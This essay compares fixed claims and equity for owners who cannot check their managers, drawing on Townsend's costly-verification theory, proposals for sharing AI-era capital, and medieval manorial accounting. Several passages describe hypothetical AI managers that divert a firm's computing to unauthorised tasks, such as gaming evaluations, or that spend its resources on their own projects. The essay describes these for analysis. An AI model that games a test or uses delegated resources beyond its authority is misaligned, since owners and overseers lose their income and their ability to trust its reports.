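# Fixed Claims or Shares for Owners Who Cannot Check Their Managers, from Medieval Leases to AI-Run Firms

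## What is the choice between a fixed claim and a share, and why might it matter for AI-run firms?

Someone who puts money or land into a business that another person runs can take payment in two basic forms. A fixed claim is a right to a sum set in advance, such as bond interest or a yearly rent. A residual claim is a right to what remains after the business has paid all its fixed claims, and a company share (equity) is the usual example. Landlords, lenders and investors have faced this choice for centuries, and it depends largely on how well the owner can see what the business earned. The choice is relevant to AI because AI systems may come to run firms that few people can understand, while more and more people depend on those firms for their income.

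### One firm, two claims

Suppose a firm earns 0, 100 or 400 in a year, each with equal chance, and only its manager sees the result. The owner can accept either a promise of 80 a year, with the rest going to the manager, or half of the earnings. The promise is a fixed claim, and the amount due under it, 80, is its face value.

| The firm earns | Promise of 80, honest report | Half share, honest report | Promise of 80, manager reports 0 | Half share, manager reports 0 |
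|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (default) | 0 | 0 (default) | 0 |
| 100 | 80 | 50 | 80 still due | 0 |
| 400 | 80 | 200 | 80 still due | 0 |

If the manager reports honestly, the half share pays about 83 in an average year and the fixed claim about 53, so an owner who trusts the manager and can tolerate bad years should take the share.

If the manager reports 0 every year, a half share of the reported earnings is also 0, so the manager pays nothing and appears to have kept the bargain. To object, the owner must first find out what the firm earned, and so must bear the verification cost. Under the promise, a report of 0 does not change the debt. The manager either hands over 80 or defaults, and the owner notices a missing payment without an audit. Default means failure to pay a fixed claim, whether the debtor cannot pay, as in the first row, or will not, as a dishonest manager might in the other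 two. Economists have built a theory of debt on this difference. The table reads "still due" because the debt's value depends on what the owner can do if the manager refuses to pay.

A manager who wants to avoid suspicion would understate earnings each year instead of always reporting 0. If the manager hides a constant fraction of earnings but still pays the promised 80 whenever the firm has it, the half share gives the owner more on average until the hidden fraction passes 36%, after which the fixed promise gives more.

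Diversion occurs when a manager takes or redirects earnings that belong to the owner, for example by hiding money. An AI manager may also divert the firm's resources to something else, so that the earnings never arise. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models this case. In the model, an AI agent splits a firm's computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing an evaluation without solving the problem behind it. The agent's reward combines the firm's expected profit with a score from the unauthorised task. The owner knows this but cannot enforce how the agent uses the capacity.

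A fixed claim gives weaker protection here. If the manager wastes 36% of what the firm could have earned, the middling year brings in only 64, which cannot cover a fixed claim of 80. In the example, the fixed claim then becomes better for the owner than the half share only when waste exceeds about 47%. Nobody yet knows how much diversion to expect. Pinter asked frontier language models for plausible parameter values, and their central answers implied fairly low diversion. This is weak evidence, because the models were in effect estimating how systems like themselves would behave.

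### Why the question arises

An AI-run firm is one in which AI systems make the operating and financial decisions, whoever owns it. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a legal form for such firms, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which people would own and AI systems would run. The owner would give an AI manager a digital key that lets its holder spend the firm's money, sign its contracts and settle its lawsuits. People would keep the residual claim, and an owner could take all the assets out as dividends and wind up the firm. Arbel and colleagues also describe the risk that an AI with wide permissions and its own goals could spend the firm's resources on its own projects.

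Their A-corp is a proposal, and Delaware's corporate law still requires human directors. But a firm whose human board approves whatever its AI systems recommend would also fit the definition, and it would need no new law.

Automation could also make some firms easier to control. Owners employ managers because nobody can write down in advance what to do in every situation. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) argues that where a decision is computable, owners can have a machine apply a fixed rule and rely less on anyone's discretion. This seems right for routine operations. A fixed rule helps much less when the owner has handed an AI system the open-ended decisions, such as what to build or whether to reinvest, and those decisions determine what remains for a shareholder.

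Few people today need to care about this choice, because most live mainly on wages. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues note that labour's share of US national income has stayed near 60% for over a century, but they think it could fall gradually towards zero as AI replaces human work. People would then live on capital they own or on redistribution, such as a universal basic income (a regular cash payment from the state to everyone).

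Their larger worry is that people could lose control of their societies without any sudden AI takeover. They argue that economies and states serve human interests fairly well partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Competition pushes firms and governments to replace those people with AI, and anyone who insists on close human oversight falls behind. As economies and states need people less, they face less pressure to serve them, and votes and consumer spending also lose force. In the milder outcome, people remain rich but no longer steer the economy. In the harsher one, they cannot afford land, energy or other basics because AI-driven activity outbids them. People cannot simply rely on the state to fix the economic half of the problem, because they would depend entirely on a government that hands out everyone's income but lives on AI profits and no longer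 needs them.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes Kulveit and colleagues' argument for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. A stall would delay the outcome they describe. But the narrower question of fixed claims and shares assumes only that many people draw a large part of their income from firms they cannot follow. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI labour to be too fast, large and complex for close human oversight, and they think AI-driven economic systems could exceed human comprehension altogether. If so, ordinary owners would be in the same position as the owner in the right-hand columns of the table, who has a report but no way to test it.

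### Who proposes cash and who proposes shares

Most writers on income after wages have asked how much control over capital people should get. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, order the main proposals on this scale. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, which for them includes full robotics.)

Philanthropy is at the bottom of Trammell and Ho's ranking: the owners of the machines make yearly transfers to everyone else because each expects the others to do so. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on this. Next is universal basic income, which gives people cash but no influence over the capital behind it except their vote for the politicians who tax and regulate firms. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns shares, votes them and passes on the dividends. Alaska's fund pays people cash, while Norway's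 pays for public services. Under universal basic capital, citizens own the shares themselves, perhaps with limits on selling them, and collect the dividends wherever the company moves. At the top, Trammell and Ho imagine adding devices that would let citizens shut down the equipment they own.

Basic income gives people cash, universal basic capital gives them shares, and a wealth fund pays them cash from shares the state holds. The fund has a residual claim, so it has less to pass on if its companies understate their profits, even though the dividend may feel like a fixed payment to the person who receives it.

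A bill that US Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026 shows how this would work. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in stock, and place the shares in a new sovereign wealth fund (PYMNTS, *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*, 2026). The plan includes dividend payments to the public and money for housing and other needs (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (McNeal, 2026) gives estimates of about $7 trillion for the fund's value and 5% a year for the initial dividend, or roughly $1,000 a person. That dividend would total $350 billion a year, which is consistent with the per-person estimate. If the companies turned out to be worth half as much, the same 5% would pay about $500 a person.

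Basic income looks closer to a fixed claim, since the state announces the amount beforehand. But unlike a bondholder, the recipient has no contract to enforce and no asset to seize, and a legislature can lower the payment without defaulting on anything. This insecurity is the usual complaint against basic income. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* treats basic income as the standard answer to mass unemployment from AI and warns that in such a world the powerful have less reason to care about everyone else. RadicalxChange's *Two radical ways to share AI ownership* argues for ownership on similar grounds, saying that a stake is harder to take away than a transfer, which lasts only as long as it is politically convenient.

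Trammell and Ho are less sure that transfers are so fragile. Rich countries already support large groups whose labour has little market value, especially the elderly, and nothing rules out a political order that does so indefinitely. They also ask why the state should hand out capital when it could hand out cash and let people buy their own. They offer three possible reasons. People might save too little or invest badly. Concentrated ownership might endanger everyone, including those who chose not to own anything. And a large fund might manage capital more cheaply than millions of small holders.

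The complaint against transfers is a good argument for owning property, but that includes bonds as well as shares. Bondholders and shareholders can both enforce their contracts in court, and neither holding is worth much if the courts stop working. *Give AIs a stake in the future* argues that, with equity, humanity's whole stake depends on today's laws, contracts and property rights surviving. Unlike bonds, shares also give their owners a vote and a part of the growth.

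*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) makes the most developed case for shares. It proposes that one or more companies develop AGI while people, funds and governments around the world buy their shares. Voting power could differ by class. In Bostrom's illustration, every share participates in profits but carries 1, 10 or 1,000 votes, and only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI might buy those with more votes. Governments would pledge not to nationalise the companies or tax them punitively. The scheme relies on existing property law, which Bostrom considers sturdier than any institution governments might invent for the purpose. Wide ownership would also give powerful people at home and abroad a personal reason to defend the companies' property rights, and give rival states a reason to race less hard.

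Bonds would partly serve this purpose, since foreign bondholders also lose if a government seizes the company. But bonds would do little to reassure a rival state that fears missing the gains from AGI or having no say in it.

People without savings cannot buy shares, and Bostrom answers this objection by comparing the plan with its likely alternatives. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0 (everyone holds the same) to 1 (one person holds everything). Bostrom puts it at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for stock ownership worldwide, against about 0.96 for a nationalised project in which every American had an equal stake and nobody else had any. Both distributions are very unequal, the gap between them is modest, and the stock figure is a rough estimate. Governments, charities and pension funds could buy shares for people who have no money to invest, which would broaden the plan but put an intermediary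 back between people and their capital. In a preamble to a later version, Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo" and says he does not have a very high level of conviction about it.

Bostrom lists disclosure rules among the reasons AI companies stay private, because filings could reveal strategy to competitors, and suggests listing in the Cayman Islands or Bermuda as one way to minimise disclosure requirements. The plan also calls for stronger boards and more internal oversight, but less disclosure would still be a problem for owners who cannot check their managers. It would open the shares to more buyers while giving each of them less information for checking the company, and shareholders need that information more than bondholders do.

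No one appears to have proposed that people live off bond-like claims on AI-run firms. Trammell and Ho mention bonds only as one of the things people could buy with a basic income. Some existing ideas fall between a bond and a share. Under a windfall clause, for example, a company commits in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits.

Anyone proposing such claims would have to weigh three drawbacks against the reduced need for verification. The firm may default, leaving the holder with less than the promised 80, or nothing. Inflation may reduce what 80 can buy. And if the firm that earned 400 in a good year later earns 4,000, the holder still receives only 80.

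## Why does a fixed claim need less checking than a share?

A false report lowers what a shareholder receives but not what the holder of a fixed claim is owed. Economists built a theory on this difference, called costly state verification, in which one side sees the outcome for free and the other must pay to see it. The theory gives a good argument for debt when a lender wants a moderate return, but a weaker one when an owner wants most of the profit. Either way, the argument depends on assumptions about audits that later economists relaxed.

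### How Townsend arrived at debt

Closely held firms issue bonds that pay a constant sum unless the firm goes bankrupt, although in standard theory a firm and its investors should share risk by agreeing on a different payment for each possible result. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) explains why real contracts are so simple by the cost of information.

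In his model, a manager sees the firm's output, y, and an investor can learn y only through an audit, which costs c and never errs. Before the year begins, the two agree which outputs will lead to an audit and how much the manager will pay at each output. When the year ends, the manager either asks for an audit or pays without one. (Townsend charges the audit to the firm. The examples below charge it to the investor, which makes the arithmetic easier.)

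Suppose the contract requires a payment of 100 when output is 250 and 120 when output is 300, with no audit in either case. A manager with 300 will claim to have 250 and pay 100, and the investor will never know. Given any two unaudited outputs with different payments, the manager will report the one with the lower payment. So the contract must require the same payment, D, at every unaudited output.

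An audit reveals y, so the payment after an audit can depend on y. But the manager decides whether to ask for an audit, and will ask only if being audited costs him less than paying D. The payment after an audit, plus any audit cost the manager bears, must therefore be less than D.

A manager who has less than D cannot pay D, so low outputs are the natural ones to audit. Townsend proves that, under his assumptions, the best contract audits every output below some cut-off and none above it. His proof relies on the manager's dislike of risk, which makes a reduced payment most helpful in the worst years. If a contract audits some middling outputs but skips some low ones, Townsend moves the audits to the lowest outputs and keeps their total probability the same, so the expected cost of auditing does not change. He then shows that the manager can have the same average income with less risk, while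 the investor is no worse off.

This contract is a bond. The manager pays D in good years. In bad years, the manager defaults, goes through an audit and pays less. The same mathematics describes insurance with a deductible, where policyholders bear small losses and the insurer inspects only large ones.

A rent that the manager can pay even in the worst year needs no audits. If a firm never earns less than 50, its owner can collect 50 a year without opening the books. The owner needs audits only when the rent is more than the firm earns in its worst year.

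With a share, the payment changes with every report, so the investor cannot stop checking over any range of outputs. *Disputes, debt, and equity* (Duncan and Nolan, 2019) explains Townsend's result by saying that an equity investor has to audit whatever the manager reports to keep the manager honest. Townsend remarks that outside shareholders must verify the profits a firm claims, and that publicly held shares therefore need more verification than debt.

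He also concedes that his model cannot explain why public shares and debt coexist. This is a serious gap, because many people hold shares in companies whose accounts they have never examined. Either someone else checks the managers of those companies, or something other than checking keeps them reasonably honest.

### What a lender saves

In a simple example, a firm's output is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 400, so it averages 200. An audit costs the investor 10, and both sides care only about their average income. The investor holds a fixed claim with face value D. If the firm defaults, the investor pays for an audit and takes all the output.

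Output falls short of D in a fraction D/400 of years. In those years the investor collects D/2 on average and pays c for an audit, and in all other years the investor collects D. On average the claim is therefore worth

D − D²/800 − cD/400.

Suppose a lender needs an average return of 100 after audit costs, and each audit costs c = 10. The face value of the debt must then be about 121.5. The manager defaults in about 30% of years, and the lender audits only in those years, so audits cost about 3 a year on average. An investor who holds a share and audits every year spends 10 a year. To earn the same return, the investor needs an average of 110 before audit costs, which takes 55% of the firm.

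The investor ends up with 100 either way, so the saving goes to the manager, who keeps about 97 a year under the debt and 90 under the share. A manager looking for outside money would therefore offer debt.

Gale and Hellwig (1985), in *Incentive-Compatible Debt Contracts*, proved in a simple model of borrowing and lending that standard debt is the best contract among those that give the borrower no reason to lie. In their version, the lender takes everything after a default, which keeps audits rare. Villamil (2005), in *Financial Contracts and the Theory of Debt*, explains that a lender who takes less than everything in default must make up the loss by raising the face value. The firm then falls short more often, and each shortfall means another audit.

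Suppose the lender in the example lets the manager keep a fifth of whatever an audit finds. To earn 100 on average, the lender must raise the face value from 121.5 to about 131. The manager will also now default in some years when it could pay in full. With an output of 150, it can pay 131 and keep 19, or default, hand over 120 and keep 30. It will default whenever output is below about 164, so the lender has to audit in 41% of years instead of 30%.

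Leniency is useful if the manager dislikes risk. In one version of Townsend's model, the manager keeps the same positive amount in every year with an audit, because the contract also insures the manager. This reason for leniency may be weaker in an AI-run firm, since an AI manager has no household to support, but that depends on what the AI values.

Gale and Hellwig also found that costly audits reduce investment. If information were free, the firm would invest until another unit of money no longer earned back its cost. When there is some chance of a costly bankruptcy, the firm invests less, because the lender must recover the expected cost of audits as well as the loan.

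In the example, high audit costs can prevent a worthwhile project from being funded. If an audit costs c, a fixed claim on the firm can return at most (400 − c)²/800 on average after audit costs, which is less than 100 once c exceeds about 117. A manager without savings then cannot borrow the 100 needed to start the project, even though it would produce 200 on average.

### What an owner saves

The lender in the example needs only half of the firm's average output. Now suppose the investor already owns the whole firm and can set any rent, and the manager will accept whatever is left.

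Raising the rent D by 1 brings in 1 more in every year when the firm can pay it, which happens with probability 1 − D/400. It also raises the chance of an audit by 1/400, which adds c/400 to the expected cost of audits. The owner should raise the rent until the expected gain equals the added cost, at D = 400 − c. The rent then yields an average of (400 − c)²/800 after audit costs. Auditing every year and taking all the output yields an average of 200 − c.

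| Cost of an audit | Best rent | Years with an audit | Owner's income from the rent | Owner's income from auditing every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 390 | 97.5% | 190.1 | 190 |
| 50 | 350 | 87.5% | 153.1 | 150 |
| 100 | 300 | 75% | 112.5 | 100 |
| 200 | 200 | 50% | 50 | 0 |

The owner gains exactly c²/800 by using a fixed rent. At c = 10 this is about an eighth of a unit, which is almost nothing. The owner sets the rent so high that the manager defaults in 39 years out of 40, so the owner has to audit almost as often as a shareholder would.

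The lender saved on audits by asking for less. If the owner cut the rent from 390 to 121.5, audits would fall from 97.5% of years to 30%, but the owner's income would fall from 190 to 100. The manager, who had been keeping almost nothing, would keep 97. An owner who can audit cheaply has no reason to give up that income just to avoid audits.

Townsend's argument explains why a lender with a limited claim should prefer debt, but it doesn't show that people who already own an AI-run firm would gain much by swapping their shares for bonds. They would gain much only if audits are expensive relative to what the firm earns, because the saving grows with the square of the audit cost. When an audit costs 200, as much as the firm's average output, an owner who audits every year ends up with nothing, while the fixed rent still brings in 50. That is only a quarter of the output, because the manager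 also keeps 50 and audits use up the other 100.

The last column of the table assumes that the shareholder audits every year. Without audits, a share of everything would bring in the full 200 from an honest manager but nothing from one who always reported 0. With the dishonest manager, the rent would be better at any of these audit costs.

### Random audits

Townsend assumed that the investor either always audits a given report or never does. This is wasteful, because the threat of an audit can keep the manager honest even if the investor doesn't audit every time. He showed this with a firm that has only two possible outputs. If the investor audits every low report and takes everything from a liar, a manager with the high output would lose far more by lying than by paying. So the investor can audit slightly fewer low reports, which saves money, and still get the truth. Townsend called this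 finding "a major criticism" of his own result.

The debt in the example above works only if the investor audits every default. A manager that has 120 and owes 121.5 must hand over all 120, so it has nothing to lose by lying. Unless an audit is certain, it will claim to have 100 and hope to keep the other 20. For random audits to work, the investor has to leave the manager some income in bad years that it would forfeit if caught lying. The payment then has to rise gradually with output, as it does under a share.

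In *Samurai Accountant*, Border and Sobel (1987) worked out the efficient schemes for an investor who sets the payments before and after an audit and the chance of auditing each report. As reported output rises, the payment rises and the chance of an audit falls. Audits are generally random, and some managers get money back after one. They model the problem as collecting a payment from someone whose wealth is hidden, so their results apply to taxes as much as to dividends.

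*Tight Samurai Accountant* (Kattwinkel and Preusser, 2025) restates the result to show that an efficient scheme avoids random audits if and only if it collects what a debt contract would. The investor can set payments in many other efficient ways, but all of them require random audits.

Their formulas also show how much auditing a half share needs in the example if audits are random. The investor should audit a report of 0 half the time, audit a report of 200 a quarter of the time, and never audit a report of 400. A manager who reports 200 pays about 133 if there is no audit and nothing if an audit confirms the report, so the average payment is 100, or half of 200. If an audit exposes a lie, the manager loses everything. A manager who has 400 and reports 0 therefore has an even chance of losing 400, an average loss of 200, which is the same as the payment for reporting honestly.

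Under this scheme, the investor audits in only 25% of years on average. To return the lender's 100 after costs, the share must be about 51%. Audits then cost about 2.6 a year, compared with 3 for the fixed claim and 10 for a share audited every year. At a cost of 10 per audit, random selection therefore removes the share's whole disadvantage. When an audit costs 200, an owner with a randomly audited 70% share nets about 64, compared with 50 from the best fixed rent.

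These figures weaken the claim that a share must need more checking than a bond. The claim holds if the investor always audits some reports and never audits the rest, but a share can need less checking than a bond if the investor can decide by lottery whether to audit a report.

But the chance of an audit has to depend on the report. According to *The Tax Compliance*, a 1986 Caltech magazine article, the economists Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde found that auditing everyone who reports income below a cut-off raises more revenue at less cost than auditing tax returns at random. The cut-off corresponds to debt. Border and Sobel improved on this rule by making an audit gradually less likely as reported income rises.

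Random audits are common in practice. Townsend mentions government audits of banks, companies' monitoring of their own divisions and, with less certainty, income tax audits. The full scheme is much more demanding, because the investor must be free to take everything from a liar and must give money to some managers whose reports prove true. Border told Caltech's magazine that he did not expect such rebates to become part of tax law, partly because it might be unfair to reward only some honest taxpayers, chosen by lot. The theory also assumes that an audit reveals the truth unambiguously. Duncan and Nolan show that unreliable audits can make ordinary debt the best contract again, because heavy penalties would then fall on honest managers too.

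Both sides must also be able to trust the lottery that decides which reports are audited. Townsend assumes that both know of a machine that produces outcomes with the agreed probabilities. An investor who promises to audit a quarter of the reports of 200 will be tempted to audit none, and a manager who is not audited in a given year cannot tell whether the investor broke the promise or the lottery passed over the report.

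### Paying for an audit after a default

Ordinary debt has a similar problem. According to Caltech's article, only managers with no reason to lie face an audit under a cut-off rule. If a manager has honestly handed over everything, an audit will find nothing more, so the investor would rather save the cost. But a manager that expects the investor to skip the audit can default in good years too. In Villamil's terms, debt with audits that are certain to happen is not efficient after the fact.

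When an audit also lets the investor seize the output, it brings in some money even from an honest manager. This helps only while audits are fairly cheap. In the owner's example, a seizure after default recovers (400 − c)/2 on average, which is less than the cost of the audit once c exceeds about 133. At c = 200 the rent is 200, so the firm has less than 200 whenever it defaults, and the owner would have to spend 200 to collect it. An owner free to decide each time would never audit, so the income of 50 in the table is available only to an owner who has made the audit unavoidable.

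This removes much of the advantage that a fixed claim seemed to offer owners of firms that are hard to understand. A fixed claim saves the most when audits are expensive, but that is also when the owner has little reason to follow through on a threat to audit.

Hvide and Leite (2007), in *Optimal Debt Contracts under Costly Enforcement*, start from Townsend's model but assume that a contract cannot commit the creditor to audits in advance, and they let the creditor audit at random. Debt is still the best contract, but creditors let some defaults pass, and borrowers sometimes default when they could have paid.

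Suppose a firm earns nothing in half of all years and 400 in the other half, and its manager owes a creditor 100. If the creditor audits a default and finds hidden money, it takes the whole 400. When the creditor audits a quarter of defaults, the manager is indifferent between paying and hiding the money, because a one-in-four chance of losing 400 is an expected loss of 100. The creditor will audit only if enough defaults are false.

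If an audit costs 10, one false default in 40 is enough to justify auditing, and the manager cheats in about one good year out of 39. If an audit costs 100, a quarter of defaults must be false, so the manager cheats in a third of good years. If an audit costs more than 200, it costs more than it recovers on average even when the manager cheats in every good year, because half of all defaults would still be honest, so the creditor never audits and the manager never pays.

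Krasa and Villamil (2000), in *Optimal Contracts when Enforcement is a Decision Variable*, also let the two sides depart from their initial plans. Debt is again optimal, even though the investor could audit at random. According to Villamil's notes, debt reveals as little information as possible along the way, which gives the parties less reason to renegotiate. As Duncan and Nolan describe the result, the investor always audits a report if the expected penalties exceed the cost of the audit, and never otherwise. The borrower still sometimes misreports.

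The two main objections to Townsend lead to opposite conclusions about debt. Investors who can commit to auditing at random can often do better with something like a share. If they cannot commit to audits at all, debt is again the best available contract, but they collect less than its face value suggests. Small investors in an AI-run firm seem closer to the second case, because each would gain little from an audit and would prefer that someone else paid for it. A bankruptcy court or a specialist auditor with a reputation to protect might carry out the promised audits for them.

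### Effort and risk

So far the manager could hide output but not change it. A separate argument for debt is that it encourages effort. The economist Robert Innes showed in 1990 that debt can be the best contract when investors see the firm's output but not how hard the manager worked. Managers keep everything above the debt's face value, so they have a strong reason to increase output. This argument would hold even if audits were free.

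In the lender's example, suppose harder work would raise output by a tenth in every year, from an average of 200 to 220. The manager would keep about 18 of the extra 20 under the fixed claim of 121.5, but only 9 if investors held a 55% share. If the manager needed at least 12 to make the extra effort worthwhile, it would do the work under the fixed claim but not under the share.

In the owner's example, however, a rent of 390 would leave the manager less than 3 of the extra 20, and the rest would go toward the rent. An owner who wants the manager to work hard has to charge a rent that the firm can usually pay. This is a better reason to accept a moderate fixed claim than the saving on audits, because higher output may make up for some of the income the owner gives up.

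Innes's result assumes that both sides are indifferent to risk, that the manager cannot lose more than the firm has, and that the investor's payment never falls when output rises. Without the last condition, a contract could pay the manager more than one unit for each extra unit of output. The manager could then borrow secretly, report the loan as output, collect the reward and repay the loan.

The result also implies that firms should raise outside money only through debt, but real firms sell shares as well. *Capacity Constraints in Principal-Agent Problems* (2024) offers an explanation. Under a capacity constraint, the best contract gives investors debt plus a fraction of the equity, and the people who run the firm keep the rest of the equity to motivate them. Outside investors can thus share in the firm's growth without destroying the manager's incentive.

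An AI manager does not get tired, but in Pinter's model the counterpart of effort is the computing capacity that the agent spends on useful work. Letting the agent keep more of the profit should lead it to spend more capacity on that work. An AI system that gained nothing from the firm's profit would have no such incentive, whatever claim the investors held.

Debt can also encourage a manager to choose a risky project over a safe one that produces more on average. Suppose the manager owes 121.5 and can choose between a project that produces 150 for certain and a gamble that produces 0 or 280 with equal chance. The gamble produces only 140 on average, but the manager keeps an average of about 79 from it and only 28.5 from the safe project, because the creditor bears most of the loss when the gamble fails. A manager that kept 45% of output and reported it honestly would choose the safe project,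 which gives it 67.5 instead of an average of 63.

Povel and Raith (2004), in *Optimal debt with unobservable investments*, prove that debt can still be the best contract despite this objection. In their model, the investor sees neither how the manager uses the money nor how much revenue comes in, and no audit is available. Only the threat of closing the firm makes the manager pay, because closure would end the manager's future benefits from running it. Under the debt contract, the manager pays the face value or, failing that, everything it has, and a larger shortfall makes closure more likely.

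In the simplest version, the contract sets the chance of closure so that the manager's expected loss equals the shortfall. If continuing the firm is worth 300 to the manager and the firm pays 60 too little, it closes with a probability of 20%, an expected loss of 60. The manager therefore bears the full cost of every shortfall and prefers the safe project, which is worth 28.5 to the manager, to the gamble, which is worth 18.5 after counting the risk of closure. Povel and Raith find that a contract may need harsher terms to induce more effort or a safer choice of project.

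Their model is the closest of these to an AI-run firm whose owners can observe only whether the money arrives. In it, investors threaten to close the firm instead of auditing it, and the threat works only if the manager values the firm's survival and believes the investors would carry it out.

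## Why did medieval lords stop running their farms and take fixed rents?

The Roman landowner Columella, who wrote a farming manual in the first century AD, believed that land earned the most when its owner supervised it, and that even an overseer usually brought in more than a tenant. But if an estate was too far away to visit easily, he advised letting it to free tenants instead of leaving it to slave overseers. Overseers there hired out the oxen, ploughed carelessly and claimed to have sown more seed than they had. They also stole grain during threshing and falsified the accounts.

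This advice applied above all to grain land, because a tenant could do it little harm but could ruin vines and trees by farming them badly. Even a tenant who pays a fixed rent on time can wear out the property. Scholars disagree about who these tenants were. *Columella 1.7*, a study of the passage, weighs a newer reading in which they were not labourers but helped administer estates, which would make them more like the managers of a firm.

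Around 1200, English lords took their land back from men who had paid fixed rents for it, a change that *Profit-and-Loss Accountancy at Norwich Cathedral Priory* (2009) describes as an administrative revolution. For most of the next two centuries, they farmed through officials who had to account for everything. They returned to fixed rents mostly after 1380. The difficulty of checking those officials helps explain why, but grain prices and wages better explain the timing.

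### How a lord farmed through a reeve

A manor was an estate whose lord let most of the land to peasants and kept the rest, the demesne, for his own profit. The demesne was typically a quarter to a third of the land, according to Salter (2026), in *Risk and Value in Medieval Leases*. Under direct management a reeve, usually one of the tenants, ran it for the lord. The official reward was small. In 1409–10 the bishop of Winchester excused the reeve of East Meon, in Hampshire, 5s of rent for the year, as a translated account in East Meon History's *Pipe Rolls 1409 10* (2014) shows. (A pound was 20 shillings, written s, and a shilling was 12 pence, written d.)

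The farming year ended at Michaelmas, 29 September, when a clerk drew up the reeve's account. Rymill (2014), in *Pipe rolls talk*, describes a clerk starting with the previous year's figures and perhaps working from notched tally sticks. The clerk listed everything the reeve should have received, including old arrears, then subtracted what the reeve had spent or handed over to find what the reeve owed.

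The account therefore measured the reeve's debt to the lord, not the farm's profit. Du Boulay, in *Late-Continued Demesne Farming at Otford*, warns that the receipts side listed only what people owed in theory. The money and grain that actually reached the lord are a better guide to an estate's value.

Next, the lord's auditors challenged the figures. Historians understand their methods largely thanks to John Drew, an amateur who translated the records of St Swithun's Priory, the cathedral monastery at Winchester, and published his findings in 1947. Turnbull (1992), in *John Summers Drew (1879-1949)*, explains that if the auditors thought the reeve had sold sheep too cheaply or paid too much for a cart repair, they crossed out the figure, wrote their own between the lines and held him liable for the difference. They also put a price on missing grain and animals. Clerks entered such charges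 as sales, although nobody had bought anything.

These fictitious sales could be trivial or large. On one Westminster Abbey manor in 1304–05 they included 20 chickens at 10d and four young ducks at 4d, according to Merton Historical Society's *WAM 27298* (2017). *WAM 27322* (2017), the society's translation of an account for 1348–49, records £4 8s 10d of them, or 22% of all receipts. Three years later they were about 1% (*WAM 27326*, 2017). The Black Death struck in 1348–49, so disruption may explain the high figure more than dishonesty does.

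On the archbishop of Canterbury's manors in 1273–74, reeves commonly blamed the weather for low yields and high expenses. The auditors did not always accept this explanation, according to *The Kilwardby Survey of 1273-4*. They knew the weather had been bad, but they could not easily tell how much of the shortfall it had caused.

### What the auditors caught and what they missed

Medieval writers expected reeves to steal. Chaucer's reeve in the *Canterbury Tales* grows rich on his lord's goods, and no auditor can catch him. Robert Carpenter wrote instructions for embezzlers, including how to hide newborn lambs by claiming the ewes were barren.

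Fraud on estates seems to have been sporadic and opportunistic in the early fourteenth century, according to Gasson's *Could farm managers in the middle ages be trusted?* (2025). Auditors fined each manager about 10 to 15 times a year for overspending, and this strictness would have made it hard to profit from false accounts. Gasson notes that undetected fraud is impossible to measure, so this conclusion rests on how closely the auditors checked. The number of fines also does not show how often managers stole. Auditors did not keep the money and would change their minds when shown good evidence, but treating managers as untrustworthy also justified the auditors' own wages.

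Distance made fraud easier, and an owner who relied on an inspector needed a way to check him too. In the 1350s Elizabeth de Clare, who lived mainly in Suffolk, Essex and London, owned manors in Dorset. She employed an official to help count the harvest on three of them, but he conspired with the local managers to steal grain worth just over £8, nearly four times his yearly wage. At Wyke Regis, in the same region, a farm manager and his wife were accused of taking grain from the workers who threshed it.

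A lord could receive honest accounts and still not know how well a farm was doing. Mate (1985), in *Medieval Agrarian Practices*, gives an example from Christ Church, the cathedral priory at Canterbury. Between 1303 and 1311 its officials spent over £56 spreading manure, lime and marl (a chalky clay) on the manor of Ebony. In 1309 marled land there yielded about 35 bushels of oats an acre, and unmarled land 22. The benefit lasted for decades, but nobody at the priory calculated this, and the monks almost stopped marling when grain prices fell. They also sowed oats more than three times as thickly at Ebony as at Bocking in Essex, and had about four times as much left per acre after setting aside seed. The monks never compared the two manors' results, though different soils may explain part of the gap.

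The audit could show whether the reeve had paid 3s for a cart repair, but it was much less useful for judging whether someone else would have farmed the land better.

### From fines to a minimum return

In 1339 a cow at Chilbolton, one of St Swithun's manors, failed to produce a calf. The auditors judged that the reeve could have prevented this, and charged him for the calf and for the 65 pounds of cheese that the cow's milk would have made. Such charges defeated the trick in Carpenter's instructions, because a reeve who had to pay for a calf either way gained nothing by pretending that it had never been born. But they were hard on an honest reeve with an infertile cow, and Turnbull treats the case as an example of how absurd the system could become.

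If auditors apply such charges to a whole farm, they create something close to a fixed claim. Suppose they expect a farm to yield 40, but its true yield varies between 20 and 60. A reeve who reports 20 must make up the missing 20. A reeve who produces 60 can report 40 and keep the rest, if nobody checks closely. The lord receives 40 in either case, as long as the reeve can pay.

Gasson finds this arrangement in some accounts from the later fourteenth century. The auditors used fines to secure a minimum return, and apparently accepted that the manager would take a cut of anything above it. The lord earned less in good years but could monitor the manager less closely and collect arrears more easily. This is the best historical evidence that lords gave up income to avoid checking their managers, because the manager stayed in place and only the terms changed.

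The arrangement still gave weaker incentives than a lease. The reeve had to present an account every year, and auditors who discovered a good harvest could raise the next target, so he had a reason to hide good harvests or avoid producing them. A tenant who improved leased land could keep the gain until the lease ended.

### How the bishop of Winchester let his manors

Salter traces the move to leases on the estate of the bishop of Winchester, one of the largest in England, with about 60 properties from London to Somerset. The bishop's clerks compiled accounts for each manor every year, and those from 1208 to 1454 survive with a few gaps. Salter followed 42 rural manors and identified 341 leases and renewals. The change took place mainly between 1350 and 1475. By 1500 the bishop had let all of this rural land.

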